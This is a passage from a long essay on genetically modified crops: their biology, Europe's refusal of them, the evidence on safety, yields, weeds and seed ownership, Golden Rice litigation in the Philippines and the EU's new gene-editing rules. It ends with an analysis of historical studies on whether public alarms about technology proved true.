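Farmers grow modified crops on more than 200 million hectares, roughly eight times the area of the United Kingdom. Nearly all of that area is maize, soybeans, cotton or rapeseed, and nearly all the plants resist insects, tolerate a weedkiller, or both.

To make a plant resist insects, scientists copy a gene from *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), a soil bacterium that organic farmers had sprayed on crops for decades. The plant then makes the bacterium's protein in its own leaves. When a caterpillar eats a leaf, its gut juices dissolve the protein and its enzymes cut it into an active form, which attaches to the gut wall and punches holes in it. Mammals lack the receptors that the protein attaches to, and they digest it quickly, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). (ISAAA promotes these crops and works with seed companies.)

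Insects can evolve resistance to Bt crops, so American regulators told farmers to plant some ordinary maize or cotton nearby as a refuge. If one in 1,000 copies of an insect gene gives resistance, and an insect needs two such copies to survive on the crop, about one insect in a million will survive. It will almost certainly mate with one of the many ordinary insects from the refuge, and the crop will kill their offspring, which have only one copy. The method fails if the plants make too little of the protein or if farmers skip the refuge. The entomologist Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues counted 26 cases by 2020 in which resistant insects had made a Bt crop less effective in the field.

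The main weedkiller is glyphosate, which Monsanto sold as Roundup. It blocks an enzyme that plants need to make three amino acids. Animals lack this enzyme because they get those amino acids from food. Scientists gave crops a bacterial version of the enzyme that glyphosate barely affects, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill everything except the crop.

### Why Europe refused

Europeans didn't refuse genetically modified food at first, although the word "Frankenfood" had been in print since 1992. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling a paste made from engineered tomatoes. It was labelled as such and cost less for its size than ordinary paste, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million tins over the next three years.

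In March 1996 the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably killed people who ate infected beef, after ministers had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe. That November the first American shipments containing herbicide-tolerant soybeans reached Europe. Soybeans go into a large share of processed food, and American traders had mixed the modified beans with ordinary ones, so shoppers couldn't avoid them by reading a label, as they could with the tomato paste.

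In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist in Scotland, said on British television that rats had suffered after eating an experimental genetically modified potato. The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, judged his experiment badly flawed, but by then the newspapers had taken up the story. The supermarket chain Iceland had already removed modified ingredients from its own-brand products, and the larger chains followed in 1999.

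The European Union approved its last genetically modified crop of the 1990s in 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified food and tracing it through the supply chain. The EU passed those rules in 2003, requiring a label on food with more than 0.9 percent modified material in any ingredient. It approved a type of modified sweet corn in 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals.

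So the pause had a condition for ending, and it did end. But the approvals that followed led to little planting. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban growing a modified crop on grounds other than safety, and more than half of them did so almost at once. Farmers in the EU now grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, nearly all of it in Spain and Portugal. Europe still imports tens of millions of tons of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly modified, to feed its animals.

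Mad cow disease explains part of Europe's hostility to modified food, but less than people often say. Britain had by far the most cases, so if the disease had been the main cause, the British should have been the most hostile. But in the EU's 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 44 percent of British respondents supported modified food, the highest share in any member country, compared with 10 percent of Greeks.

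The sociologist George Gaskell and colleagues compared European and American surveys from 1996 and 1997 in *Science* (1999). Americans trusted their food regulators much more than Europeans did. Europeans did at least as well on textbook biology, but were more likely to believe menacing claims about modified food. Only 35 percent of Europeans, compared with 45 percent of Americans, rejected the false claim that ordinary tomatoes don't contain genes while modified ones do.

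In a later paper, Gaskell's group argued that the lack of benefit to shoppers was enough to explain most of the opposition. Farmers could weed more easily and seed companies made sales, but the bread was no cheaper or tastier, and people who saw no benefit had no reason to accept even a tiny risk. The group also found that Europeans would accept some risk from an application they thought useful, such as a medicine, but opposed any application they thought morally wrong, however useful or safe it seemed. This is why they accepted insulin made with the same technique.

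Americans may have accepted modified food partly because they didn't notice it. In a 2006 poll for the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, only about a quarter thought they had ever eaten any, though nearly everyone had. Companies were more cautious about plants that Americans would have eaten more or less directly. An insect-resistant potato disappeared from the market after McDonald's and other buyers turned it down around 2000, and Monsanto shelved a modified wheat in 2004, partly because American farmers feared losing their export customers.

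Vermont briefly required labels on genetically modified food in 2016. The economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that opposition to modified food there fell by 19 percent compared with the rest of the country. This suggests that labels can reduce opposition, although seed companies long resisted them because they thought a label would look like a warning. The evidence comes from one small state, but it fits the history of the tomato paste.

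### Is the food dangerous?

There is more evidence about whether modified food is safe to eat than about any other fear of these crops, and this fear was almost certainly wrong about the crops now on sale. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that the food carried a different risk from food made with conventionally bred crops. The committee looked at chemical comparisons, animal feeding trials and disease trends in whole populations. North Americans had been eating modified food for nearly 20 years, while western Europeans had eaten very little. If the food caused cancer, obesity, kidney disease, autism or food allergies on a noticeable scale, disease trends in the two regions should have diverged after 1996, and they hadn't.

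Comparisons like this can miss a small effect, because diets and diagnoses changed for many other reasons. Feeding trials are also limited, since most last only about 90 days. The most famous long trial, by Gilles-Éric Séralini in 2012, reported tumors in rats that ate herbicide-tolerant maize for two years. He used groups of ten rats from a strain in which tumors are common anyway, and the journal retracted the paper. The EU then paid for a two-year study with larger groups, which found no harm. Alison Van Eenennaam and Amy Young, animal scientists in California, compared records for more than 100 billion American farm animals from before and after modified feed arrived, and found no decline in their health. Later reviews agree. Nina Gloriani, a former dean of public health at the University of the Philippines, told the judges at ISAAA's seminar that data from 2016 to 2025 had confirmed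 no adverse effects.

The fear was partly reasonable, because a new gene can carry a new hazard. In the 1990s a seed company moved a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to improve them as animal feed. Tests showed that the new protein would cause reactions in people with nut allergies, and the company dropped the project before selling anything. It therefore makes sense to test each crop. The National Academies committee recommended judging new plants by their characteristics rather than by the method that produced them, because conventional breeding can also make a plant more toxic.

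The safety of the herbicide is a separate question from the safety of the food. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classed glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, but American and European regulators disagreed. A study of about 54,000 American pesticide applicators found no overall link between glyphosate and the lymphoma at the center of the lawsuits against its maker. Recent research on infants is more worrying. Emmett Reynier and Edward Rubin (2025), economists at the University of Oregon, compared rural American counties that were well suited to herbicide-tolerant seeds with those that were less suited, before and after the seeds were introduced. Birth weights fell and pregnancies became shorter in the well-suited counties relative to the others. In Brazil, Mateus Dias, Rudi Rocha and Rodrigo Soares found about 500 more infant deaths a year downstream of areas that had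 adopted modified soybeans.

Neither study measured how much glyphosate individual mothers had absorbed, and something else that spread with the new soybeans could explain part of the results. If the findings hold up, though, the people harmed were those living near the fields or downstream of them, while most Europeans had pictured harm to people eating the food.

### Yields, income and pesticides

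Companies promised more food and less spraying, and opponents said the crops delivered neither. Both sides argue about a 2014 meta-analysis by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim, two agricultural economists then at the University of Göttingen. They averaged the differences found in 147 studies that compared modified with conventional crops on farms or in field trials.

| Average effect of adopting | All crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
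|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | +22% | +25% | +9% |
| Quantity of pesticide | −37% | −42% | +2% |
| Spending on pesticide | −39% | −43% | −25% |
| Farmers' profit | +68% | +69% | +64% |

Insect-resistant crops greatly reduce spraying, but herbicide-tolerant ones don't, a difference that is lost in the average for all crops. Yields also rose about 14 percentage points more in developing countries than in rich ones. This makes sense because a Bt gene raises yields by preventing losses to insects, so a farmer in Iowa who already controls them with chemicals has less to gain than a farmer in India who doesn't.

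Critics objected that many of the original studies didn't report how uncertain their results were, so Klümper and Qaim couldn't give more weight to the more precise ones. They also noted that a large share of the studies covered insect-resistant cotton, much of it in India, and that a kilogram of one pesticide can be far more toxic than a kilogram of another. The most serious objection is that better farmers may adopt new seeds first, in which case some of the extra yield comes from their skill rather than the seeds.

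A randomized trial avoids this last problem. In Bangladesh, researchers from the International Food Policy Research Institute randomly chose which of 200 villages would receive insect-resistant eggplant and which would get an ordinary variety. The villages with the resistant eggplant harvested 51 percent more and sprayed much less. Eggplant is a favorable case, though, because the caterpillar that attacks it bores into the fruit, where sprays can't reach it.

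The gains may also fade. Qaim and Jonas Kathage followed Indian cotton farmers from 2002 to 2008 and found that Bt cotton raised yields by 24 percent and profits by half. K. R. Kranthi, a former head of India's cotton research institute, and the anthropologist Glenn Stone looked at a longer period in 2020. They concluded that national yields owed more to fertilizer and other changes, that pests had adapted, and that farmers were spending more on insecticide than before Bt cotton arrived. Both accounts can be true, since an early adopter's gain says little about the state of the pest 15 years later. (The claim that Bt cotton set off a wave of farmer suicides in India is wrong. The suicide rate among farmers showed no jump when it spread.)

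The National Academies committee found no sign that modified crops had sped up the long rise in American yields. Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender, economists in Copenhagen, compared yields before and after modified seeds came out, for crops with and without modified varieties, in countries that allowed the seeds and countries that banned them. They found higher national yields with modified seeds, especially in poor countries. The companies' promise of higher yields was therefore partly true, but least so in the rich countries where people argued about the crops most.

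Opponents were closer to the truth about spraying on herbicide-tolerant crops. Edward Perry and colleagues examined records from thousands of American farms from 1998 to 2011 and found that farmers who planted glyphosate-tolerant soybeans used 28 percent more herbicide than those who didn't. Adjusted for toxicity, the two groups' use was about equal. The gap in quantity grew over the period because weeds were becoming resistant to glyphosate.

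### Weeds and wildlife

If farmers spray the same weedkiller on the same fields every year, the few weeds that survive it will produce most of the next generation. Farmers can't plant a refuge as they do for insects, because that would mean growing a field of ordinary weeds. Glyphosate now fails against more than 50 weed species in at least some places. One of them, Palmer amaranth, can grow taller than a person and make several hundred thousand seeds per plant.

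Critics predicted in the 1990s that weeds would become resistant to glyphosate, though Monsanto scientists had argued that this was unlikely. Weeds can also develop resistance without modified crops, and the first glyphosate-resistant weed appeared in Australia in 1996, where nobody was growing these crops. But the crops let farmers rely on one chemical over tens of millions of hectares. Companies responded with crops that also tolerate older herbicides such as dicamba, which can drift onto other fields. In 2017 dicamba damaged about 3.6 million acres of American soybeans that lacked the gene for tolerating it.

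The effect of herbicide-tolerant crops on wildlife depends on the herbicide that farmers would otherwise have used. From 1999 the British government paid for an unusually good experiment in which farmers split about 60 fields each of beet, maize and spring rapeseed, growing a herbicide-tolerant variety on one half and an ordinary one on the other. The modified beet and rapeseed had fewer weeds and weed seeds, and fewer bees or butterflies. The modified maize had more, because the usual maize herbicide at the time killed weeds more thoroughly.

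The case of the monarch butterfly shows that a vivid warning can be wrong about the cause. In 1999 researchers at Cornell University reported that monarch caterpillars died after eating leaves dusted with Bt maize pollen, and the monarch became a symbol of the campaign against modified crops. Later field studies found too little pollen on the leaves to matter, except from one variety that companies then withdrew. But monarch caterpillars eat only milkweed, which grew among the maize and soybeans. John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser estimated in 2013 that the American Midwest had lost 58 percent of its milkweed since 1999, which they attributed mostly to the herbicide glyphosate. Other researchers, using museum specimens, think the decline began around 1950.

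In a newer study, Dennis Engist, Frederik Noack and colleagues tracked American birds as modified crops spread. The overall effect was small, with gains for insect-eating birds and losses for birds that eat plants and seeds. This is roughly what less insecticide and fewer weeds would produce.

### Who owns the seed

The facts supported people who objected to corporate control. A farmer who buys patented seed usually signs an agreement not to replant the harvest. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer who had bought cheap mixed soybeans from a grain elevator, planted them, sprayed them with glyphosate and saved seed from the plants that survived. After a series of mergers, four companies sell more than half of the world's commercial seed. The US Department of Agriculture found that seed prices for the main modified crops rose 463 percent between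 1990 and 2020, while crop prices rose 56 percent. Farmers kept buying, so most must have thought the seeds were worth the price, but they had fewer sellers to choose from.

Some versions of the complaint were wrong. A 1998 patent described seeds that grow into sterile plants, which campaigners called "terminator" seeds, but no company ever sold them. The patent on the first glyphosate-tolerant soybean expired in 2015, and farmers may now save its seed. The complaint also fits some crops badly. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), an officer of MASIPAG, a Filipino network of farmers and scientists, warns that corporate seeds will replace traditional ones and trap smallholders in debt. The rice he opposed came from two public research institutes.

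### What refusal cost

In 2022 Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim estimated the effect on the climate if Europe grew modified crops as widely as the United States does. They used the yield gains from the 2014 meta-analysis to work out how much less land the same harvest would need, then estimated that the spared land could store 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, equal to 7.5 percent of the emissions from European farming.

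The estimate is probably too high. It applies worldwide average gains to a continent with good pest control, and it assumes that higher yields spare land. Higher yields may spare land worldwide but have the opposite effect locally, as when herbicide-tolerant soybeans made it more profitable to plow up land in Argentina and Brazil. Hansen and Wingender's study, which relies less on such assumptions, implies that without modified crops the world would have needed 3.4 percent more cropland to produce its 2019 harvest, and that national bans have limited the gain to about a third of what it could have been.

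Poor countries have more to lose from refusing modified crops. In 2002, with nearly three million Zambians short of food, Zambia's government rejected American maize because some of it was modified, and President Levy Mwanawasa called it poison. His officials also worried that farmers would plant the grain and hurt future exports to Europe. Zambia could have prevented planting by milling the maize first, as neighboring countries did, instead of refusing it. Relief agencies found other food. Kenya banned imports of modified food in 2012, citing Séralini's rat study, and kept the ban for ten years, nine of them after the study was retracted.

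Justus Wesseler and colleagues (2017) estimated the effects of such delays by calculating how much more food each crop would have supplied and how many malnourished children that might have saved. They put the cost of a one-year delay to insect-resistant cowpea in Nigeria at $33 million to $46 million, and the number of lives lost at 100 to 3,000. The high estimate of lives lost is 30 times the low one, so the calculation is mainly evidence that the loss is unlikely to be zero. Regulators also weren't the only obstacle, since many African farmers can't get good conventional seed either.

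### Golden Rice

Supporters of modified crops cite Golden Rice more than any other case. Ordinary white rice has no beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Too little vitamin A can blind children and weaken their resistance to infection, and a study in *The Lancet Global Health* attributed about 105,000 child deaths in 2013 to it. In 2000, scientists in Switzerland and Germany announced a rice that makes beta-carotene, and a version with up to 23 times as much followed in 2005. Poor farmers would pay no royalties and could save the seed.

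Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life since 2002 because Golden Rice was delayed. They assumed that farmers could have begun growing it in 2002, which is doubtful because the 2000 version had too little beta-carotene to do much good. Stone and Dominic Glover, a development researcher, blame much of the delay on problems with the plants. The developers first bred from a line in which the new gene had landed inside a gene that the plant needs to grow properly. The offspring yielded poorly, and the developers had to start again with another line. Still, the rules for field trials slowed the work of finding and fixing such problems, and in 2013 protesters tore up a trial in the Philippines.

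Children can get vitamin A in other ways. Governments hand out high-dose capsules, companies add the vitamin to oil and flour, and breeders have produced an orange sweet potato that provides it without genetic engineering. These methods miss many children, so supporters argue for adding a vitamin A rice that their families would eat anyway.

The Philippines approved Golden Rice and a Bt eggplant for commercial growing, but opponents challenged both in court. According to the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024), they complained that the authorities hadn't consulted the public properly, that there were no independent risk assessments, and that a study from India showed the rice's beta-carotene breaking down quickly in storage. In an earlier case brought by MASIPAG and Greenpeace, the Supreme Court in 2015 upheld an order stopping trials of the eggplant, citing the precautionary principle, but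 reversed itself seven months later because the trials had already finished.

On April 17, 2024, the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for both crops and ordered their developers to stop growing them, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about their effects, as Bautista reported in the Philippine Daily Inquirer. That August the court kept the order in force, and PhilRice, the public institute that develops the rice, appealed. In December 2025 the order still stood while the Supreme Court reviewed the case, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

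The court's phrase comes from the Rio Declaration, but stopping a crop because its safety isn't fully certain is much closer to the stricter Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, a test no crop could meet. ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice* notes that food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had all cleared the rice. The country's science academy, NAST PHL, objected in *More national scientists, academicians and top scientists signed* (2024) that the decision amounted to another moratorium on both crops.

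Filipino farmers meanwhile grow 741,000 hectares of modified maize. ISAAA cites surveys in four provinces in which Bt maize raised productivity by an average of 30 percent, though the seed costs about twice as much. In April 2026 the government also approved a modified rice with extra iron and zinc, which should supply 30 to 50 percent of what preschool children need. The difference between feed and food may explain part of this pattern, since much of the maize goes to animals while people eat eggplant and rice directly, but the approval of the second rice suggests that it isn't the whole explanation. Whether a crop is stopped seems to depend a good deal on whether somebody has challenged its permits.

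It also isn't clear that the wider public refused Golden Rice. In a survey of 333 Filipino adults, described in ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026), willingness to eat the rice depended mostly on whether people expected to find it in shops and had reliable information. The sample is too small to represent the country, but these are ordinary shoppers' concerns.

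MASIPAG's deeper argument is that malnutrition comes from poverty and falling wages, and that governments should fix those instead of altering rice. Poverty is the larger cause, but a child who lacks vitamin A this year can't wait for wages to rise, and governments can do both.

### Europe's rules for gene-edited plants

The older methods insert a gene, often from an unrelated species, at a place in the plant's DNA that scientists can't choose. Gene editing, developed mostly after the EU wrote its rules in 2001, lets them change the plant's own DNA at a chosen spot. The change may be identical to a natural mutation, in which case scientists can't tell the two apart with a laboratory test. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the rules for modified crops covered gene-edited plants anyway.

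On June 17, 2026, the EU replaced that position with its *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The law limits the size and number of their genetic changes, allowing more changes in plants with more copies of their genome. Once the authorities confirm that a plant qualifies, the EU treats it almost like a conventional plant. Plants with more complicated changes go into category 2. They still need a risk assessment, authorization and a label, and national governments can ban farmers from growing them. A plant with a gene from a species it couldn't be crossed with stays under the old rules.

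Several provisions respond to the old objections:

- Plants edited to tolerate a weedkiller can't enter category 1, because of resistant weeds and heavier spraying.
- Neither can plants edited to make a known insecticide, which might harm pollinators.
- Companies must declare any patents on a category 1 plant in a public database, though offering licenses on fair terms is voluntary.
- Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants for now.
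- Bags of category 1 seed must carry a label, but food made from the plants need not.

The first two rules group insect-resistant plants with herbicide-tolerant ones, though the evidence on spraying is good for insect resistance and poor for herbicide tolerance. A Bt crop can replace sprays that kill far more kinds of insects than its own protein does. Lawmakers probably found it easier to exclude both traits that people had fought over.

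The lack of a food label is the most contested part of the regulation. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) includes a statement accusing lawmakers of abolishing "minimum rights" for consumers and breeders. A label was possible even though no test could verify it, because organic food and free-range eggs also depend on paperwork. The regulation already tracks the seed so that farmers and food companies can avoid it, and shoppers will have to rely on those businesses. *Court papers reveal Defra's secret bid*, published by the campaign site GMWatch, reports that a court found England's similar rules were made unlawfully, and that the government then decided to go on without labels.

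Europeans seem to distinguish between kinds of genetic modification. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, 55 percent supported apples with a gene from another apple, while 33 percent supported apples with a gene from another species. General worry may also have fallen. In 2010, 66 percent said they were worried about genetically modified organisms in food, and in 2019, 27 percent picked genetically modified ingredients from a list of concerns. The change of question probably explains some of the drop.

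The new rules took effect on July 16, 2026, but will apply only from July 17, 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the old rules. In *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) regret that Europe still has no comparable route for edited farm animals and microbes.

### Which fears were right

The most vivid fear about genetically modified crops, that eating them would poison people, was mistaken about the crops on sale. Fears about weeds, heavier herbicide use and dependence on a few seed companies were partly right, but few people pictured those harms as clearly.

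Other objections were about values. In 2010, 70 percent of Europeans agreed that modified food is fundamentally unnatural. A feeding trial can't refute that belief, and people are entitled to choose food on that basis, as they do when they buy kosher or organic food. But the objection justifies a label rather than a ban, since a ban also restricts people who don't share it. The demand to know what is in the food was reasonable from the start, and American companies hurt themselves by fighting it.

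Europe's pause from 1998 to 2004 was defensible on the evidence of the time, because the crops were new, Europeans had plenty to eat, the delay did them little harm, and the pause ended once the labelling rules existed. Continuing to refuse insect-resistant crops was probably a mistake in places with serious pests, because by about 2010 the safety evidence was strong and the crops would have replaced insecticide. The decision on herbicide-tolerant crops is much closer, and I wouldn't call refusing them mistaken. Their benefits were mostly convenience and lower costs for farmers, and weeds did develop resistance.

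Kenya's ban and the order against Bt eggplant look worse. Both governments could have allowed the crop, watched for problems and withdrawn it if any appeared. The people who lost out from the refusals were also poorer than most of those who had argued for refusing. The Golden Rice order is also hard to defend, even if the rice helps only modestly, because the risk of growing it is small and a country can stop planting it after any harvest.

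## Whether vividness predicts truth across many past alarms

On the evidence of the time, refusing the supersonic airliner and pausing gene splicing were wise, Germany's early reactor closures were probably mistaken, and some refusals of modified crops were wise while others were mistaken. Four cases are too few to show whether a vivid picture makes a refusal more likely to be right. Even a result of three or more mistaken refusals would happen 31 percent of the time if each verdict were a coin toss. The actual verdicts are close to an even split, which would happen 38 percent of the time if half of all such refusals were wise and 21 percent of the time if three quarters were. It would take about 30 cases to tell those two rates apart with reasonable confidence.

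The four cases also aren't a fair sample, because people remember them for the fights. A list of famous fights, however long, leaves out inventions that frightened the public for a few years and then became ordinary, warnings that a committee heard and dismissed, and hazards that worried only a few doctors. To learn whether vividness predicts truth, researchers need to compare alarms that gripped the public with alarms that didn't.

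### Mazur's 31 warnings

In the 1970s Edward Lawless and his team found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had alarmed part of the American public. They wrote up 45 of them in detail, meaning these to be representative but following no strict rule in choosing them. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur took 31 health warnings from this collection, all dating from 1948 to 1971, and asked which had turned out to be true. He used old cases because scientists had since settled many questions that were still open when Lawless's book appeared in 1977. RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004) lists the contraceptive pill, the insecticide DDT, thalidomide, asbestos and the sweetener cyclamate among the cases.

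Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, then looked for signs that a newspaper reader could have used at the time to tell them apart. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book, warnings from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared by themselves than if the news was already full of other health threats. "Hyped" warnings, which sources or journalists had made unusual efforts to publicize, were no more and no less likely to be true than the rest.

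Someone who knew only that a health warning of this kind was in the news should therefore have given it about a 58 percent chance of being valid. That is the base rate, the share of past warnings that proved valid (18 out of 31). Learning that people were heavily hyping the warning should not have changed that estimate. To see why, imagine 310 warnings in the same proportions, 180 valid and 130 false, and suppose that people hyped half of each group. Then 90 valid warnings and 65 false ones would be hyped, and 90 out of 155 is again 58 percent. Hype would count against a warning only if people hyped false warnings more often than valid ones. If they hyped 40 percent of the valid warnings and 80 percent of the false ones, only 41 percent of the hyped warnings would be valid.

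The source of a warning did affect how likely it was to be true. If half of the warnings came from research institutions and these were true exactly twice as often as the others, the overall rate of 58 percent would split into about 77 percent for the institutions' warnings and 39 percent for the rest. A reader deciding whether to worry would have learned much more from who was speaking than from how frightening the story was.

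With only 31 cases, the true base rate could easily be anywhere from about 41 to 74 percent, and the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect of hype. If people hyped about half of the warnings, and hyped warnings were true 20 percentage points less often, a study of this size would clearly detect the difference only about one time in five. Mazur's result is good evidence against the idea that frightened publics are nearly always wrong, or nearly always right, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects in either direction.

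His most famous case, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), breaks two of his rules. The book warned that DDT and other pesticides were poisoning wildlife and perhaps people. Carson had scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen, not as a researcher at an institution. Her readers also remembered other alarms, including a false one in 1959 about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Yet she was right that DDT badly harmed birds.

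The case also shows that refusing DDT could be wise in one country and mistaken in another, though the warning was equally true in both. DDT had saved millions of lives by killing the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The United States had already eliminated malaria, so it gave up little when it banned most uses of DDT in 1972. A poor country with many malaria cases had much more to lose, and the international treaty that now restricts DDT still allows it for malaria control.

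### How far publicity stands in for vividness

Mazur measured how hard people promoted a story, not how vividly the public pictured the danger. Campaigners can spend months promoting a dull warning, while a frightening one may need no help. Promotion and vividness probably go together, because heavy coverage puts images in front of more people. But coverage also depends on what politicians are doing. In *American Generation of Environmental Warnings*, Mazur (2009) found that reporting on global warming rose and fell at nearly the same times in the newspapers of the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland and Australia, as did reporting on bird flu. He traced the surge in concern about bird flu in October 2005 to officials in Washington hurrying to prepare for a pandemic.

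Other evidence suggests that news coverage is a bad sign for a scientific claim. StatsChat (2012), a statistics blog, discussed a comparison of ten heavily reported publications with earlier and later research on the same questions. It concluded that journalists prefer surprising findings, which are more likely to be wrong, and that the duller studies contradicting them go unreported. This is consistent with Mazur's result, because he compared only warnings that had already become public controversies. Any preference for surprising claims had already affected which warnings he compared, and he found only that extra promotion after that point made no difference.

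A closer test of vividness is whether two alarms that used the same picture were both right. *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* (Mazur, 1996) describes such a pair from the 1950s. Left-wing protesters campaigned against radioactive fallout from bomb tests, and right-wing protesters campaigned against adding fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay. Few people joined both movements, but Mazur found their arguments almost interchangeable. Both described an invisible poison that misguided leaders were forcing on everyone, that built up in living things and would cause cancer.

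The protesters were right about fallout, which put radioactive iodine into milk and probably caused thousands of thyroid cancers. The case against fluoride was much weaker. Some opponents said it caused nymphomania or made people susceptible to communism, and nearly a tenth of the American water supply had always contained some fluoride without obvious harm. Voters still rejected fluoridation in most local referendums. As with the "Frankenstein" foods, the shared picture did little to help people tell the serious hazard from the minor one.

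Refusing fluoride may still have been reasonable at first. Mazur thinks health professionals were reckless to promote it nationwide as early as 1951, when the safety data were only crude comparisons of death and disease statistics between towns with more and less natural fluoride. Scientists had a much better case by the 1990s. Towns that waited for that stronger case lost some protection against tooth decay, but fluoride toothpaste, on sale from the mid-1950s, made up for part of the loss.

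Most of the warnings in Mazur's collection also differ from the cases of vivid foresight because they concerned things that people already used. Americans had sprayed DDT for years before *Silent Spring*, and doctors had used X-rays since the 1890s. A warning about a product in use can rest on sick patients or dead birds, but a warning about a technology that hardly anyone has used has to rest on theory, analogy or laboratory tests. So 58 percent is probably too high a starting estimate for that kind of warning.

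### The 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner began instead with cases that somebody had called false alarms. They found 88 by searching for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and by interviewing people from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few books, including Mazur's, so the two collections overlap.

They checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national reviews, and then journal articles if there were no reviews. They accepted a case only if it met their strict definition of a regulatory false positive, in which "high confidence" that the risk was absent means at least 67 percent.

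| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Cyclamates |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Only one of the four accepted false positives was a refusal of a new technology. In the first of the other three, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 because it expected Southern corn leaf blight, a fungus, to destroy much of the crop as it had the year before. The fungus came back but did far less damage. In the second, the government was too eager to use a technology. Experts advising President Ford in 1976 voted unanimously to vaccinate everyone against swine flu, and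 officials had vaccinated about 40 million people when reports of a rare nerve disease made them stop. An adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until an epidemic appeared, but the committee never properly discussed this. In the third, the US required a warning label on saccharin, an old sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that this doesn't happen in people.

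The fourth case, food irradiation, is the kind of refusal at issue. Processors pass gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams through food to kill germs and insects. This doesn't make the food radioactive, but the word "irradiation" suggests that it does. American regulators allowed it for wheat and potatoes in 1963, then withdrew permission for canned bacon in 1968 because animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. Hansen and Tickner consider that decision completely reasonable at the time. By 1981 the World Health Organization had reviewed the studies and found irradiated food safe at ordinary doses, and regulators later approved the treatment for spices, fruit and meat. Shoppers remained reluctant, and food companies still seldom use it.

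Hansen and Tickner think this refusal did consumers little harm, because cleaner farms and factories can also keep food safe. But American health officials estimate that contaminated food still makes about 48 million people in the country ill each year and kills about 3,000, which suggests that the factories have not become clean enough. The Department of Agriculture had calculated that the benefits of irradiation would be more than twice its costs. By the 1980s, refusing irradiation was probably a mistake, though a modest one, since irradiation would have prevented only some of the illness.

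The nitrite case turned out better. Nitrites protect cured meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, but in the late 1970s scientists found that they can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. American regulators decided against a ban because it would have brought back a danger of botulism. They lowered the limit on nitrites and required bacon producers to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of the compounds. The concern was justified, and regulators addressed it without refusing the product.

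### What four out of 88 can show

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) concluded in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, the original version of the study, that worry about false positives isn't a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle. But their definition of a false positive leaves out every mistaken refusal in which the risk was real and the replacement was worse. Nuclear power is on the list of 88, and Hansen and Tickner reject it as a false positive because critics of the American slowdown considered only accidents and radiation, not waste and cost. They mention the complaint that the country burned more fossil fuel as a result, but they don't weigh the deaths from the smoke.

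The risk analyst Cox thought it an excellent idea to test the precautionary principle against real cases, but he criticized this work for using doubtful criteria. For dioxin, he says, it treated an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence of danger. He also says it treated regulators' deliberately high estimates as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. By such standards, he argues, even a nonexistent risk could count as real.

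Hansen and Tickner reply that any such sorting is partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They say they made their method as transparent as possible so that others can repeat it, and that the large number of cases makes them confident in their main finding. But the number of cases doesn't answer Cox, because applying a doubtful rule to more cases doesn't make the results less doubtful. Still, even if Cox is right about all 28 "real" risks, that would make them uncertain without proving that any of them was a false alarm.

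The share of false alarms depends heavily on how the uncertain cases are counted. Excluding the 13 cases in which critics ignored some of the risks or a remedy would have created new ones leaves 75. By Hansen and Tickner's definition, 4 of these, or 5 percent, were false alarms. Counting the 11 alarms that led to no regulation as false raises the figure to 20 percent. That is too high, because one of the 11 is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured women. If all 32 uncertain cases were false as well, the figure would be 63 percent.

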